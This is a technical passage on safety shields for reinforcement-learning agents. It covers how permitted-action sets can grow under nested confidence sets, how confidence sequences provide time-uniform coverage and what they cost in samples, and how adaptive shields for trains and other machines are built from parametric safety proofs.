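Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and Pacman. They compared four sources for the model:

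- the true transition probabilities
- plain estimates of them
- intervals with a known transition graph
- intervals with an unknown graph and a known minimum probability for every transition that exists

A simulator supplied the samples, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%. The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

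The agents met the required safety level whenever the interval data were enough to build a shield. In the slippery variant of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were too wide for any shield to guarantee that level. With more samples, the rewards approached those obtained with the true probabilities.

The safety measurements are coarse because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even if all 45 episodes from three seeds are safe, a violation probability of about 6% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. The proof is stronger evidence for safety than the experiments, which mainly show how much data the shield needs before it allows good rewards. The experiments do not test the growth result, because no shield changed during learning.

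### Choosing the permitted actions jointly

Huynh and colleagues limit the risk of a whole run by choosing the permitted actions of all states jointly. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) calls such a choice a multi-strategy, which is sound if every policy that complies with it meets the specification. Huynh and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program to look for the sound multi-strategy that permits the most state-action pairs. A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here there is one such variable for each action in each state.

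Narrower intervals can let this method permit more actions. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can take a fast action, whose estimated chance of success is 0.78, or use a medium-speed action twice. The program permits only the fast action when the intervals around the estimates are ±0.10, but permits both when they are ±0.05.

A multi-strategy that is sound for every model in B_{k−1} is also sound for every model in the smaller set B_k, so the largest possible number of permissions never falls. But the program may reach that number with different actions.

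Suppose a robot crosses a hall, a ramp and a yard in turn. In each place it has a slow action without risk and a fast action that may make it slip, and the risk limit for the whole run is 0.10.

| Update | Bound for the hall | Bound for the ramp | Bound for the yard | Largest set of fast actions within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | any one of the three |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | ramp and yard |

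At update 1, even the ramp and yard together have a worst-case risk of 1 − 0.94² = 0.116, so the program permits only one fast action, which may be the one in the hall. At update 2, the ramp and yard together have a risk of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Pairing the hall with either would give 0.126. The program now permits the fast actions on the ramp and in the yard and revokes the one in the hall, although the bound for the hall has not changed. Ties can also cause revocations. If the bounds had not changed after update 1, the solver could still have returned a different fast action at update 2.

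An additional constraint that every earlier permission remain in place prevents this. With nested sets, the constrained program always has a solution because the old multi-strategy is still sound. However, the robot may then have to keep a poor early choice. If it keeps the fast action in the hall, the bound for the ramp must fall to about 0.02 before the program can add the ramp.

The difficulty extends beyond this optimisation problem. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* that probabilistic guarantees have no maximally permissive policy, so several permissive policies may be needed. The impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues shows why with a two-branch MDP. From the start, the agent moves to a left or a right state with probability 0.5 each. In both states it can choose a safe action or one that certainly fails, and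 the probability of failure over the whole run must not exceed 0.5.

A policy that takes the failing action in only one of the two states, left or right, is safe. A shield that never interferes with safe policies must therefore permit the failing action in both states, since in the left state it cannot observe what the agent would have done in the right one. But an agent that takes the failing action in both states fails with certainty.

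Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield permits the failing action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. They also give a way to build shields in which the system adds one recorded choice at a time and keeps it if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. These shields can only grow, but the order of the additions determines which permissions are still possible later.

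Heck and colleagues prove that updating such a shield between episodes is safe, but that updating it at every step within an episode can allow unsafe policies. Suppose the shield in the two-branch example starts with only the safe actions. When the agent reaches either branch, the system can add the failing action there, since the total risk is then 0.5. Each resulting shield is safe on its own, but the agent fails whichever branch it takes.

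The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the impossibility result because the agent must commit in advance to a division of its risk budget. At the start, it can assign a budget of 1 to the left state and 0 to the right one, or the reverse, with an expected budget of 0.5 either way. With an exact β, every policy that is safe in the worst case has such a division. The shield can permit all of these policies because the division fixes how much risk the agent has reserved for the branch that did not occur.

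### Shields that use only the transition graph

Some shields do not use probabilities. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) disables every action that may lead to an error state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the computation as a game in which the environment chooses among all possible transitions. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then adds every state in which each of the agent's actions has at least one dangerous successor, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits an action if none of its possible successors is dangerous.

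When the transition graph is known, more data cannot change which actions this shield permits. The robot's fast action remains blocked after any number of attempts, because a slip is possible. The threshold shield behaves the same way when θ = 0.

If the graph is unknown, whether the permitted-action sets shrink or grow depends on which transitions the system assumes at the start. It can begin with the transitions it has observed and add new ones as they occur. Every addition gives the environment more options, so the dangerous set can only grow and the permitted-action sets can only shrink. Alternatively, the system can begin by treating every transition as possible and remove those that the data rule out, in which case the permitted-action sets grow.

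Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min, which the system needs in order to remove transitions. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of an action's observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains for any other successor, so the system can remove all the unobserved ones.

This step is compatible with the running intersection. B_0 is then the set of all distributions that assign each state a probability of either zero or at least p_min. Intersecting the sets never reduces the lower bounds, so a transition stays removed once the data have ruled it out. The growth theorem therefore applies to a threshold shield over these sets.

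Ruling out transitions under this assumption takes many observations. A model with 400 states and four actions has 400² × 4 = 640,000 conceivable transitions. If an error probability of 0.05 is divided equally among them for a single update, and an action has always led to the same state, the Clopper–Pearson bound rules out every other successor after 333 attempts for p_min = 0.05, and after about 1,700 for p_min = 0.01. An action with several observed successors needs more attempts, because the lower bound on each successor's probability is below its estimate. Until then, the worst case may include a direct transition to an unsafe state, even if the agent has never seen one. Setting p_min too high is dangerous because the system can then rule out a transition that exists.

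### Learners that change the states

Tappler and colleagues do not assume that the transition graph or the states are known in advance. Their system records what the agent observes, such as the type of ground and the positions of nearby pits. The learning algorithm IOALERGIA arranges these records in a tree and merges two nodes if statistical tests find no difference between what follows them. The merged nodes become the states of the model. At every update the system repeats this with all the data so far, so it can merge the nodes differently and produce different states.

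The running intersection cannot be applied directly to these models, because when a state splits in two or merges with another, its confidence set has no counterpart in the next model. A split can also make an old permission wrong. Suppose the model treats two floor tiles as one state, and the fast action slips with probability 0.02 on one tile and 0.14 on the other. If the agent visits both equally often, the slip probability of the merged state is 0.08, and a shield with θ = 0.10 permits the action. Once the model separates the tiles, the shield should block the action on the slippery one, but a shield that carried over the old interval would still permit it there, because that interval estimates the average for the two tiles.

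The shield of Tappler and colleagues also starts with every action permitted. During training, the system assumes that an action with unknown effects leaves the agent where it is, so the shield does not block the action merely for lack of data. For the final shield, they propose assuming instead that such an action leads to an unsafe state. Switching assumptions can revoke many actions at once, even if the agent has collected no new data.

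The experiments tested the method in 24 gridworlds, with 30 updates of 1,000 episodes each and 30 repetitions. The shield looked two steps ahead. In the fourth-smallest of the zigzag worlds, where pits lie close to the direct route, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest zigzag worlds, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. In another group of worlds, where the pits may have been farther from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference.

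The results for shielded agents also varied more between repetitions. In the largest zigzag world, the number of safety violations still differed widely at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest this may be because learned models miss safety-relevant information. A system could use their method to find a suitable set of states and then keep that set fixed. It could then estimate intervals for the transitions and intersect them, provided the chosen states determine what happens next.

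## What the guarantee requires of the statistics, and what it costs

With the running intersection, a permission stays in force after the update that granted it, even if it was granted by mistake. In the example with five checks, the operators allowed for this by giving each interval an error probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05. This was possible because they knew in advance how many checks there would be and how many attempts would precede each one. When a system learns from an agent's own experience, neither is usually known in advance, so the system needs intervals that are correct at any number of attempts. For the same type of bound, such intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so the agent has to wait longer for permissions.

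### Repeated use of ordinary intervals

An ordinary 95% interval for a slip probability contains the true value with probability at least 0.95, provided the operators chose the number of attempts in advance. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, point out that recomputing such an interval after collecting more data invalidates this guarantee. Each new interval is another chance to miss the true value, and the running intersection contains that value only if every interval does.

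If every update used a separate batch of data and each interval had a 0.05 probability of missing the true value, the chance that 14 intervals were all correct would be 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, so their running intersection would be more likely to miss the true value than to contain it. When each update pools all the data so far, successive intervals tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance of at least one miss grows more slowly. For 95% intervals around a normally distributed estimate, checked at equal spacing, that chance is about 14% after five checks and 19% after ten.

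This chance keeps growing towards 1. The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Law of the iterated logarithm* describes as a refinement of the strong law of large numbers. The strong law says that an average converges to its expected value, and the refinement says how large its deviations are along the way. For independent attempts with a slip probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the estimate keeps returning to a distance from p of almost

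√( 2p(1 − p) · ln ln n / n ).

An ordinary interval has a half-width of c/√n for some constant c. Because ln ln n grows without limit, the deviations eventually exceed this half-width, whatever the value of c. If a system checks such an interval after every attempt, forever, the interval will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. A running intersection loses the true value at the first such miss and cannot regain it.

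For Hoeffding intervals with p = 0.5, the deviations in the formula reach the half-width only when n is about e^(2/δ). For δ = 0.05, that is e⁴⁰, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ attempts, and the number is even larger when slips are rarer. Hoeffding's inequality leaves a wide margin because it has to hold for every p. But the margin does not prove that the intervals are all correct at once, and tighter intervals have a smaller margin.

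Statisticians know the problem from experiments in which researchers collect data until a result becomes significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces criticism of this practice to the 1940s and quotes Francis Anscombe's 1954 name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". A shield does the same thing if it uses ordinary confidence intervals to test an action at every update and keeps the permission once the action has passed.

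### Coverage at every update

The confidence sets have time-uniform coverage if

Pr( the true probabilities lie in C_k for every k ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A sequence of sets with this property is called a confidence sequence. Ordinary confidence intervals satisfy a weaker condition, that for each k separately, the kth set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Different sets can miss the truth in different runs, so a large share of runs may include at least one set that misses it.

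Intersecting the sets in a confidence sequence does not reduce coverage. Let B_k be the intersection of C_1 through C_k, and let E be the event that every C_k contains the true probabilities. If E occurs, every B_k contains them too. Conversely, if every B_k contains them, so does every C_k, because B_k is a subset of C_k. The two events are the same, so the running intersections have exactly the coverage of the original sets.

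*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) credits this observation to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967. In *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, Turner and Grünwald (2022) describe the running intersection as the set of values that a series of tests has not yet rejected. Each possible value is a hypothesis that the system retests whenever data arrive, and a single rejection rules it out permanently. Time-uniform coverage means that the probability of ever rejecting the true value is at most δ.

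The growth theorem requires B_k to be nonempty, which is true whenever E occurs because B_k then contains the true probabilities. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set of permitted actions only grows and never includes an action whose true risk exceeds θ.

### Counts that depend on the outcomes

The simplest way to get time-uniform coverage for K updates is to give each interval an error probability of δ/K. This works if the number of attempts before each update is fixed. But when an agent learns under a shield, the number of attempts at each action depends on earlier outcomes, because those outcomes affect what the agent chooses and what the shield allows.

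Suppose the true slip probability is 0.10 and the system uses the exact binomial upper bound with an error probability of 2.5%, which is the upper limit of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. This bound falls below 0.10 after 36 attempts without a slip, after 54 attempts with one slip and after 70 attempts with two. If the operators choose one of these numbers of attempts in advance, the bound is too low with a probability of at most 2.5%.

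Now let the robot stop trying the fast action as soon as its record is good enough at one of these counts, and otherwise continue to 70. The probability that it stops with a bound that is too low is

0.0225 + 0.0135 + 0.0099 = 0.0459,

where the three terms are the chances of stopping this way after 36, 54 and 70 attempts. The system computes only one interval, so there are no other updates over which to split the error probability, and yet the error is almost twice the stated level. The fault lies in the count, which depends on the robot's luck.

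Such dependence is common in learning systems. A shield that blocks an action after a run of slips also stops the system from collecting data about that action. An agent takes an action more often if the action has worked well. If a slip ends an episode, episodes without slips contain more attempts, so the number of attempts in the first hundred episodes depends on the slips.

We can treat the outcomes of the fast action as a list written before learning starts. Each time the robot attempts the action, it reveals the next entry. The robot's choices and the shield's permissions determine how many entries have been revealed by update k, but they do not change the entries. If the interval is correct at every position in the list at once, it is also correct at whatever position the robot has reached.

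*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) proves that coverage at all counts is equivalent to coverage at every random count, even one chosen with hindsight, and to coverage under every stopping rule that uses only past data. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *L14 Confidence sequence* give a short proof of the less obvious direction. It uses the rule that stops the first time an interval excludes the true value. If any interval in the sequence is wrong, this rule stops at a wrong one, so if the rule's error probability is at most δ, the probability that any interval is wrong is also at most δ. A system therefore needs coverage at all counts to be protected against every way the agent might collect its data.

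The argument assumes that each time the agent takes a given action in a given state, the environment draws a new successor from the same distribution. It also assumes that the agent chooses its action before seeing the outcome. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) imposes the same condition on adaptive experiments that test explanations of how neural networks work. Those experiments estimate an average over a fixed mix of tests, so they need weights to correct for any change in the mix. A shield doesn't need weights because it estimates the successors of each action separately.

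If the intervals are correct at every count, the guarantee holds no matter when or how often the system recomputes the shield, whether daily, after every episode or whenever an operator asks. The system can also intersect the intervals after every attempt, even if it recomputes the shield only occasionally, and any tighter bound it finds this way doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Bounds that hold at every count

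If the agent cannot take an action more than N times, because training has a fixed number of steps, the system can split δ equally over all counts from 1 to N. The half-width after n attempts is then

√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

This covers random counts, but only up to N. An equal split amounts to a union bound over a preset horizon, and *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) warns that such a bound does not cover arbitrary stopping rules.

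Without a limit, equal shares are impossible because there are infinitely many counts, so the shares have to shrink. Asiaee gives count n the share

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²).

The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the shares add up to δ. Putting δ_n into Hoeffding's formula gives the half-width

√( ln( π²n² / (3δ) ) / (2n) ).

The formula is easy to apply but wasteful, because it adds up the individual error probabilities and ignores how much the errors overlap. For example, the estimates after 10,000 and 10,001 attempts differ in a single outcome, so their intervals are nearly always right or wrong together.

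A more economical method treats the data as a betting game. Take a candidate value q for the slip probability and a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against q. After n attempts with m slips, the bettor predicts a slip at the next attempt with probability

r = (m + 1) / (n + 2).

If the robot slips, the capital grows or shrinks by the factor r/q. If it does not slip, the factor is (1 − r)/(1 − q). When q is the true slip probability, the expected factor is

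q · r/q + (1 − q) · (1 − r)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the bettor cannot expect to gain. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is a martingale. When q is wrong, the predictions in the long run are better than q and the capital grows.

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If a bettor whose capital is the martingale stops on reaching 1/δ, the expected capital is still at most 1. The runs that reach 1/δ contribute at least 1/δ times their probability to that expectation, so their probability is at most δ.

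After n attempts, the confidence set contains every value q against which the bettor's capital is below 1/δ. The true value leaves the set only if the capital against it reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ, so the system does not need to divide δ among the values of n.

For the robot, the bettor's capital against q has the closed form

1 / ( (n + 1) · C(n, m) · q^m · (1 − q)^(n−m) ),

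where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m attempts out of n. If the robot never slips, the capital against q = 0.10 is 1/((n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ), which passes 20 after 69 attempts. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is then below 0.10. This construction is a beta mixture, because it averages over many possible slip probabilities with a beta distribution as the weight. According to Howard and colleagues, it goes back to Jean Ville's work of 1939.

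Howard and colleagues derive sequences of this kind for many types of data. Their normal mixture is convenient because it gives an explicit half-width. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it is

(1/n) · √( (n/4 + ρ) · ln( (n/4 + ρ) / (δ²ρ) ) ).

The parameter ρ determines the number of attempts at which the bound is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. For δ = 0.05, setting ρ to about m/33 makes that number m. The operators have to choose ρ before they see the data, but the bound holds at every count whatever value they choose.

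The half-width of the normal mixture falls at the rate √(ln n / n). Howard and colleagues also construct a "stitched" bound with the slightly faster rate √(ln ln n / n). They divide the counts into blocks, each ending at twice the count at which it began, and give each block its own bound and a share of δ. The number of blocks up to n grows only like ln n, so the penalty for splitting grows like ln ln n. For outcomes between 0 and 1 their formula gives a half-width of

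0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n ).

By the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate. But an interval with a better rate can still be wider at a given sample size. In one comparison by Howard and colleagues, the normal mixture stayed narrower than the stitched bound over about three orders of magnitude of sample size, and they consider mixtures the better choice in practice.

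A model with many uncertain transitions needs a confidence sequence for each one. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) handles a similar case by fixing each sequence's share of δ before the evaluation starts. After that, repeated inspection and data-dependent stopping need no further correction. A shield can divide δ among its transitions in the same way. The shares need not be equal, so the operators can give a larger one to a transition into a hazard if they decide this before seeing the data.

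### The price in samples

Howard and colleagues compare one of their mixture bounds with the usual normal-approximation interval, which is valid only for a single large sample of fixed size. Their bound is less than twice as wide over five orders of magnitude in sample size. If a bound is twice as wide, it can take about four times as many samples to reach the same precision.

For a shield, a Hoeffding interval is the more relevant comparison because it has a guarantee at any fixed sample size. With one transition, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, a single planned check gives a half-width of 0.0136. Splitting δ over 100 planned checks increases it to 0.0204. Getting back to 0.0136 takes ln(4,000)/ln(40) ≈ 2.25 times as many attempts.

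The increase is smaller in a model that already divides δ among its transitions. With 1,000 transitions, Hoeffding's formula uses ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6 for a single check and ln(4,000,000) ≈ 15.2 for 100 checks, so the system needs about 43% more samples. The percentage falls as the number of transitions grows, because the 100 checks always add ln(100) ≈ 4.6 to a logarithm that is already larger. If the Pacman maze of Galesloot and colleagues had one uncertain transition for each of 472,000 state-action pairs, the increase would be 27%.

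The table compares the constructions. The last two columns give the number of attempts per action that each bound needs to match the half-width of a single check after 10,000 attempts. That half-width is 0.0136 for one transition and 0.0230 for 1,000 transitions.

| Bound | Counts covered | Half-width at n = 10,000, one transition | Attempts needed, one transition | Attempts needed, 1,000 transitions |
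|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, single check | one planned count | 0.0136 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hoeffding, equal split over 100 checks | 100 planned counts | 0.0204 | 22,500 | 14,300 |
| Hoeffding, equal split over all counts up to the last | all up to a limit | 0.0254 | 38,600 | 19,300 |
| Hoeffding with shares 6δ/(π²n²) | all | 0.0336 | 72,000 | 29,900 |
| Stitched bound | all | 0.0211 | 24,400 | 15,200 |
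| Normal mixture tuned for 10,000 | all | 0.0152 | 12,500 | 11,300 |

The normal mixture covers every count and is still narrower than the equal split over 100 checks. With 1,000 transitions, it needs only 13% more samples than a single check. The number of extra samples needed for time-uniform coverage thus depends heavily on the construction, and the simplest one that covers all counts needs the most.

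The normal mixture adds little width near the count for which the operators tune it. The version in the table has a half-width of 0.447 after 100 attempts, compared with 0.136 for a single check at that count, so a shield that used it would grant few early permissions. Tuning for 100 attempts instead gives half-widths of 0.152 after 100 attempts and 0.0178 after 10,000. Howard and colleagues recommend tuning for a low count when the operators are unsure, because the bound loosens slowly at higher counts.

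The bounds in the table also don't account for how much the outcomes vary. When slips are rare, the outcomes vary little, and an interval that uses this can be much narrower. Howard and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations each for an event with probability 0.01. Their Hoeffding-type sequence was far too wide, while a beta-binomial mixture and a sequence based on the observed variance were much narrower and still controlled the error. A third method, which inserted the estimated variance into the normal mixture, gave even narrower intervals but excluded the true value too often.

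Asiaee reports that betting sequences, which also adapt to the variance, needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than Hoeffding-type sequences. Those experiments measured properties of neural networks, so the factor may differ for a shield. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) give an explicit formula in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*. Among formulas of this kind, it gave the narrowest intervals they found for tracking changing averages over sample sizes up to about a million.

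### Who pays for time-uniform coverage

Whether nesting requires stronger statistics depends on what the system would otherwise guarantee. An agent acts under every shield in the sequence, so a system that guarantees safety throughout learning needs all the confidence sets to be correct at once, whether or not it intersects them. The running intersection uses the same sets with the same δ, so nesting adds no statistical requirement for such a system.

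A system without nesting could use a weaker guarantee, that each shield on its own is correct with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and 100 updates, up to five confidence sets could then be wrong on average. This might be acceptable where an unsafe action does little damage and the next update is likely to correct the mistake. Ordinary intervals are enough for this weaker guarantee if the counts are fixed, so a system that switches from it to nested sets does incur the full penalty shown in the table.

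A single shield built from a fixed dataset, like those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, also doesn't need the extra samples. In a model with 1,000 transitions, using the equal split over 100 checks would require 43% more samples and bring no benefit, because no later shield could forbid an action that this one allows.

In an intermediate case, a simulator or supervised trials fix the counts and the operators plan only five updates. Splitting the error probability equally among the five checks then takes 44% more samples than a single check if the model has one transition, and 15% more if it has 1,000. In a large model, this equal split needs only slightly more samples than a well-tuned mixture, but it is not valid once the agent's experience determines the counts.

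Intersecting the intervals recovers little of the extra width, so the main reason to do it is to keep permissions from being withdrawn. Turner and Grünwald compared confidence sequences with and without intersection for the difference between two probabilities, using a simulated stream of length 100, and found that it improved the intervals "albeit slightly". Howard and colleagues note that intersected intervals may be much smaller, but this should be unusual with pooled data, because each new interval tends to be narrower than the last and to lie mostly inside it. In the example with five checks, the gain was only 0.006 at the third check and had disappeared by the fifth.

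### How long the robot waits

With a wider interval, the upper bound on the slip probability takes more attempts to fall to θ. The next table gives the number of attempts before a shield with θ = 0.10 permits the fast action, again with δ = 0.05 for this one transition. In one column the robot never slips, and in the other it slips once in every twenty attempts. The numbers for the split over planned checks hold only if one of the checks falls at exactly that number of attempts.

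| Bound | Valid if outcomes affect the counts? | No slips | One slip in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, single check | no | 185 | about 740 |
| Hoeffding, equal split over 100 checks | no | 415 | about 1,660 |
| Hoeffding with shares 6δ/(π²n²) | yes | 889 | about 4,170 |
| Normal mixture tuned for 1,000 | yes | 262 | about 920 |
| Beta mixture | yes | 69 | about 400 |

At ten supervised attempts an hour, a robot that slips once in twenty attempts would wait 74 hours under the single Hoeffding check, 92 hours under the normal mixture and 417 hours under the shares 6δ/(π²n²). The beta mixture needs only 40 hours, even though it covers every count rather than just one, because it uses the exact distribution of slips and is therefore narrower. Time-uniform coverage still requires more attempts than an equally exact single check. A robot that never slips would need 69 attempts under the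 beta mixture, but 36 under a single check with a Clopper–Pearson interval.

The shield blocks the action during this wait, so the operators have to get the attempts from supervised trials, a simulator or earlier data. A wider interval increases the number of attempts they need.

The delay also grows quickly as the true risk approaches the tolerated level. With Hoeffding intervals and the normal mixture, the number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/(θ − p)², where p is the slip probability. At p = 0.05, the robot needs about 180 more attempts with the normal mixture than with a single check to get the same permission. At p = 0.09, it needs about 23,000 attempts with a well-tuned normal mixture and about 18,400 with a single check, a difference of about 4,600.

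## Methods that keep only the tightest bounds

Some learning systems store a bound on each unknown quantity and replace it only when new data give a tighter one. For intervals, this is equivalent to taking the running intersection. Research on safe exploration used this rule first, and recent shields for trains and other physical machines also follow it. Both differ from a shield for an interval MDP in what they learn and how they keep all the bounds correct at once.

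### A train that learns how well it brakes

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, derive shields from proofs that experts complete before the machine runs. The experts write a controller that states which commands are allowed in each situation, then prove it safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical motion. During operation, the shield only has to check the agent's proposed command against a formula. If the command fails, the shield substitutes a fallback such as full braking.

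In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point on the track. The agent commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is g·u + d, where the gain g and the offset d are unknown. The shield stores a lower and an upper bound on g and an upper bound on d. If the strongest braking command is b, the train can certainly brake at the rate

g_low · b − d_high.

A train at speed v can stop within a distance of v² divided by twice this braking rate. The shield permits an accelerating command if the train could still stop in time after one control cycle at the highest acceleration the command might cause.

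Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s and is 300 m from the stopping point. Commands range from −1 to 1 m/s², and a control cycle lasts one second.

| | Early bounds | Later bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain g | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Offset d (m/s²) | at most 0.10 | at most 0.05 |
| Guaranteed braking rate (m/s²) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Distance needed if the train first accelerates fully for one cycle | 345 m | 284 m |
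| Does the shield permit full acceleration? | no | yes |

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted command preserves. In the train example, the invariant is that the train can stop in time at the guaranteed braking rate. Feng and colleagues require a proof that tighter bounds never make the invariant false, so new knowledge cannot turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The train example meets this requirement because tighter bounds can only raise the guaranteed rate.

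This requirement covers safe states but not permitted commands. A controller could meet it while allowing full acceleration under loose bounds and forbidding it under tighter ones, as long as some safe command always remained available. In the train example, permissions for accelerating commands do grow, because tighter bounds lower the highest possible acceleration and raise the guaranteed braking rate. To rule out revocation in general, a designer has to check every test in the controller this way.

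The experts must also prove that the invariant implies safety, that every safe state has at least one permitted command, and that each rule for computing a bound is sound. The four case studies required 32 proofs. The proof software completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user needs less than an hour for each of the other five.

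### Bounds that depend on the position

In a second train example, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration that varies with position. The experts know an upper limit for this acceleration and know that it changes by at most L per metre. A bound at one position therefore gives a bound at every other position, looser by L for each metre in between.

As the train moves, its current bound loosens at this rate until a new measurement, or an old bound from a closer position, gives a tighter one. The shield may therefore permit acceleration at one point and block it further along the track. This doesn't revoke the earlier permission, because the train is in a different state. When the train returns to a stretch it has already measured, the system can reuse the old bounds.

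### The error budget

Because measurements are noisy, each new bound may be wrong. The system starts with an error budget equal to the allowed error probability δ, and each inference uses a part ε of it. An inference policy decides when to compute a bound, which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use. Engineers can write this policy, or the agent can learn it.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The system combines measurements y_i from positions x_i, using weights λ_i that add up to 1. The new bound at position x is

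Σ λ_i · ( y_i + L · |x − x_i| ) + σ · z_ε · √( Σ λ_i² ),

where z_ε is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The first sum raises each measurement by the most that the slope's effect can have changed since then. The last term allows for noise, and it shrinks when the system averages many measurements.

The best number of measurements depends on the track and the sensor. The table uses two settings from the experiments. The margins assume one measurement per second at 30 m/s and ε = 10⁻⁸. The returns (total reward per run) are those Feng and colleagues report for policies that combine the available measurements at every step or every twentieth step.

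| Setting | Margin, newest measurement only (m/s²) | Margin, average of the last 20 (m/s²) | Return, every step | Return, every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven track, precise sensor (L = 0.002, σ = 0.001) | 0.006 | 0.57 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Even track, noisy sensor (L = 0.00001, σ = 1) | 5.6 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

On the even track, a single measurement is useless because its margin exceeds the known limit of 2.5 m/s². A learned inference policy reached a return of 9.1 in both settings.

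The system subtracts ε from the budget before it evaluates a bound and does not add it back if the bound is looser than the stored one. If ε exceeds the remaining budget, the system skips the inference. Once the budget is used up, the system infers no further bounds from measurements, but the agent can keep acting under the existing ones indefinitely.

The inference policy may use the time and place of each measurement, but not its value. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable of ten measurements, each with a 1% chance of giving a wrong bound, and count only that measurement's 1%, although the chance of error is almost 10%. Keeping the tightest of several bounds is sound if the system counts the error probabilities of all of them.

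The system also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, although several inferences within a single cycle may share one. Measured values affect the bounds, the bounds affect which commands the shield permits, and the commands affect where the train goes next. The train's state therefore contains some information about earlier values, and a policy that knows the state could use it to favour old measurements that came out well.

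By the safety theorem, every state of the run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the run lasts. The theorem assumes that the initial state satisfies the invariant, the initial bounds are correct, and the machine and its sensors behave as modelled. While all the bounds are correct, the logical proof rules out unsafe states. Each inference introduces a wrong bound with probability at most ε, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. Unlike the threshold shield, this method has no tolerated risk θ, so δ covers only statistical error.

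### The case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations of two train tasks, a robot that has to find a bridge at night, and an aircraft that has to avoid another aircraft. They compared their shield with no shield and with a shield with fixed bounds, and averaged their results over three random seeds. The first train task, in which a train repeatedly hauls goods over the same hill, had an error budget of 10⁻³ for all its training. The other tasks had a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode.

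| Task | Training steps | Return, no shield | Return, bounds that tighten | Return, fixed bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 80,000 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, uneven tracks | 400,000 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, even tracks | 400,000 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 400,000 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 400,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

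No shielded agent crashed at these budgets. Learning the bounds recovered most of the return lost under fixed bounds, and the agent could do the bridge task only when it learned them. Under fixed bounds, the uncertainty about the bridge's position remained too large for the robot to cross. With the learning shield, the robot walked to the river, switched on its lamp and followed the bank until it had located the bridge. The shield allowed every action the robot needed to collect these data, whereas the robot with the fast action needs supervised trials.

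In the hill task, the results also depended heavily on the statistical method. The sensor noise was uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s². With 20 measurements and ε = 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.35 m/s², while Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives about 39 m/s². With Chebyshev bounds, the agent's return was 5.4, no better than with fixed bounds.

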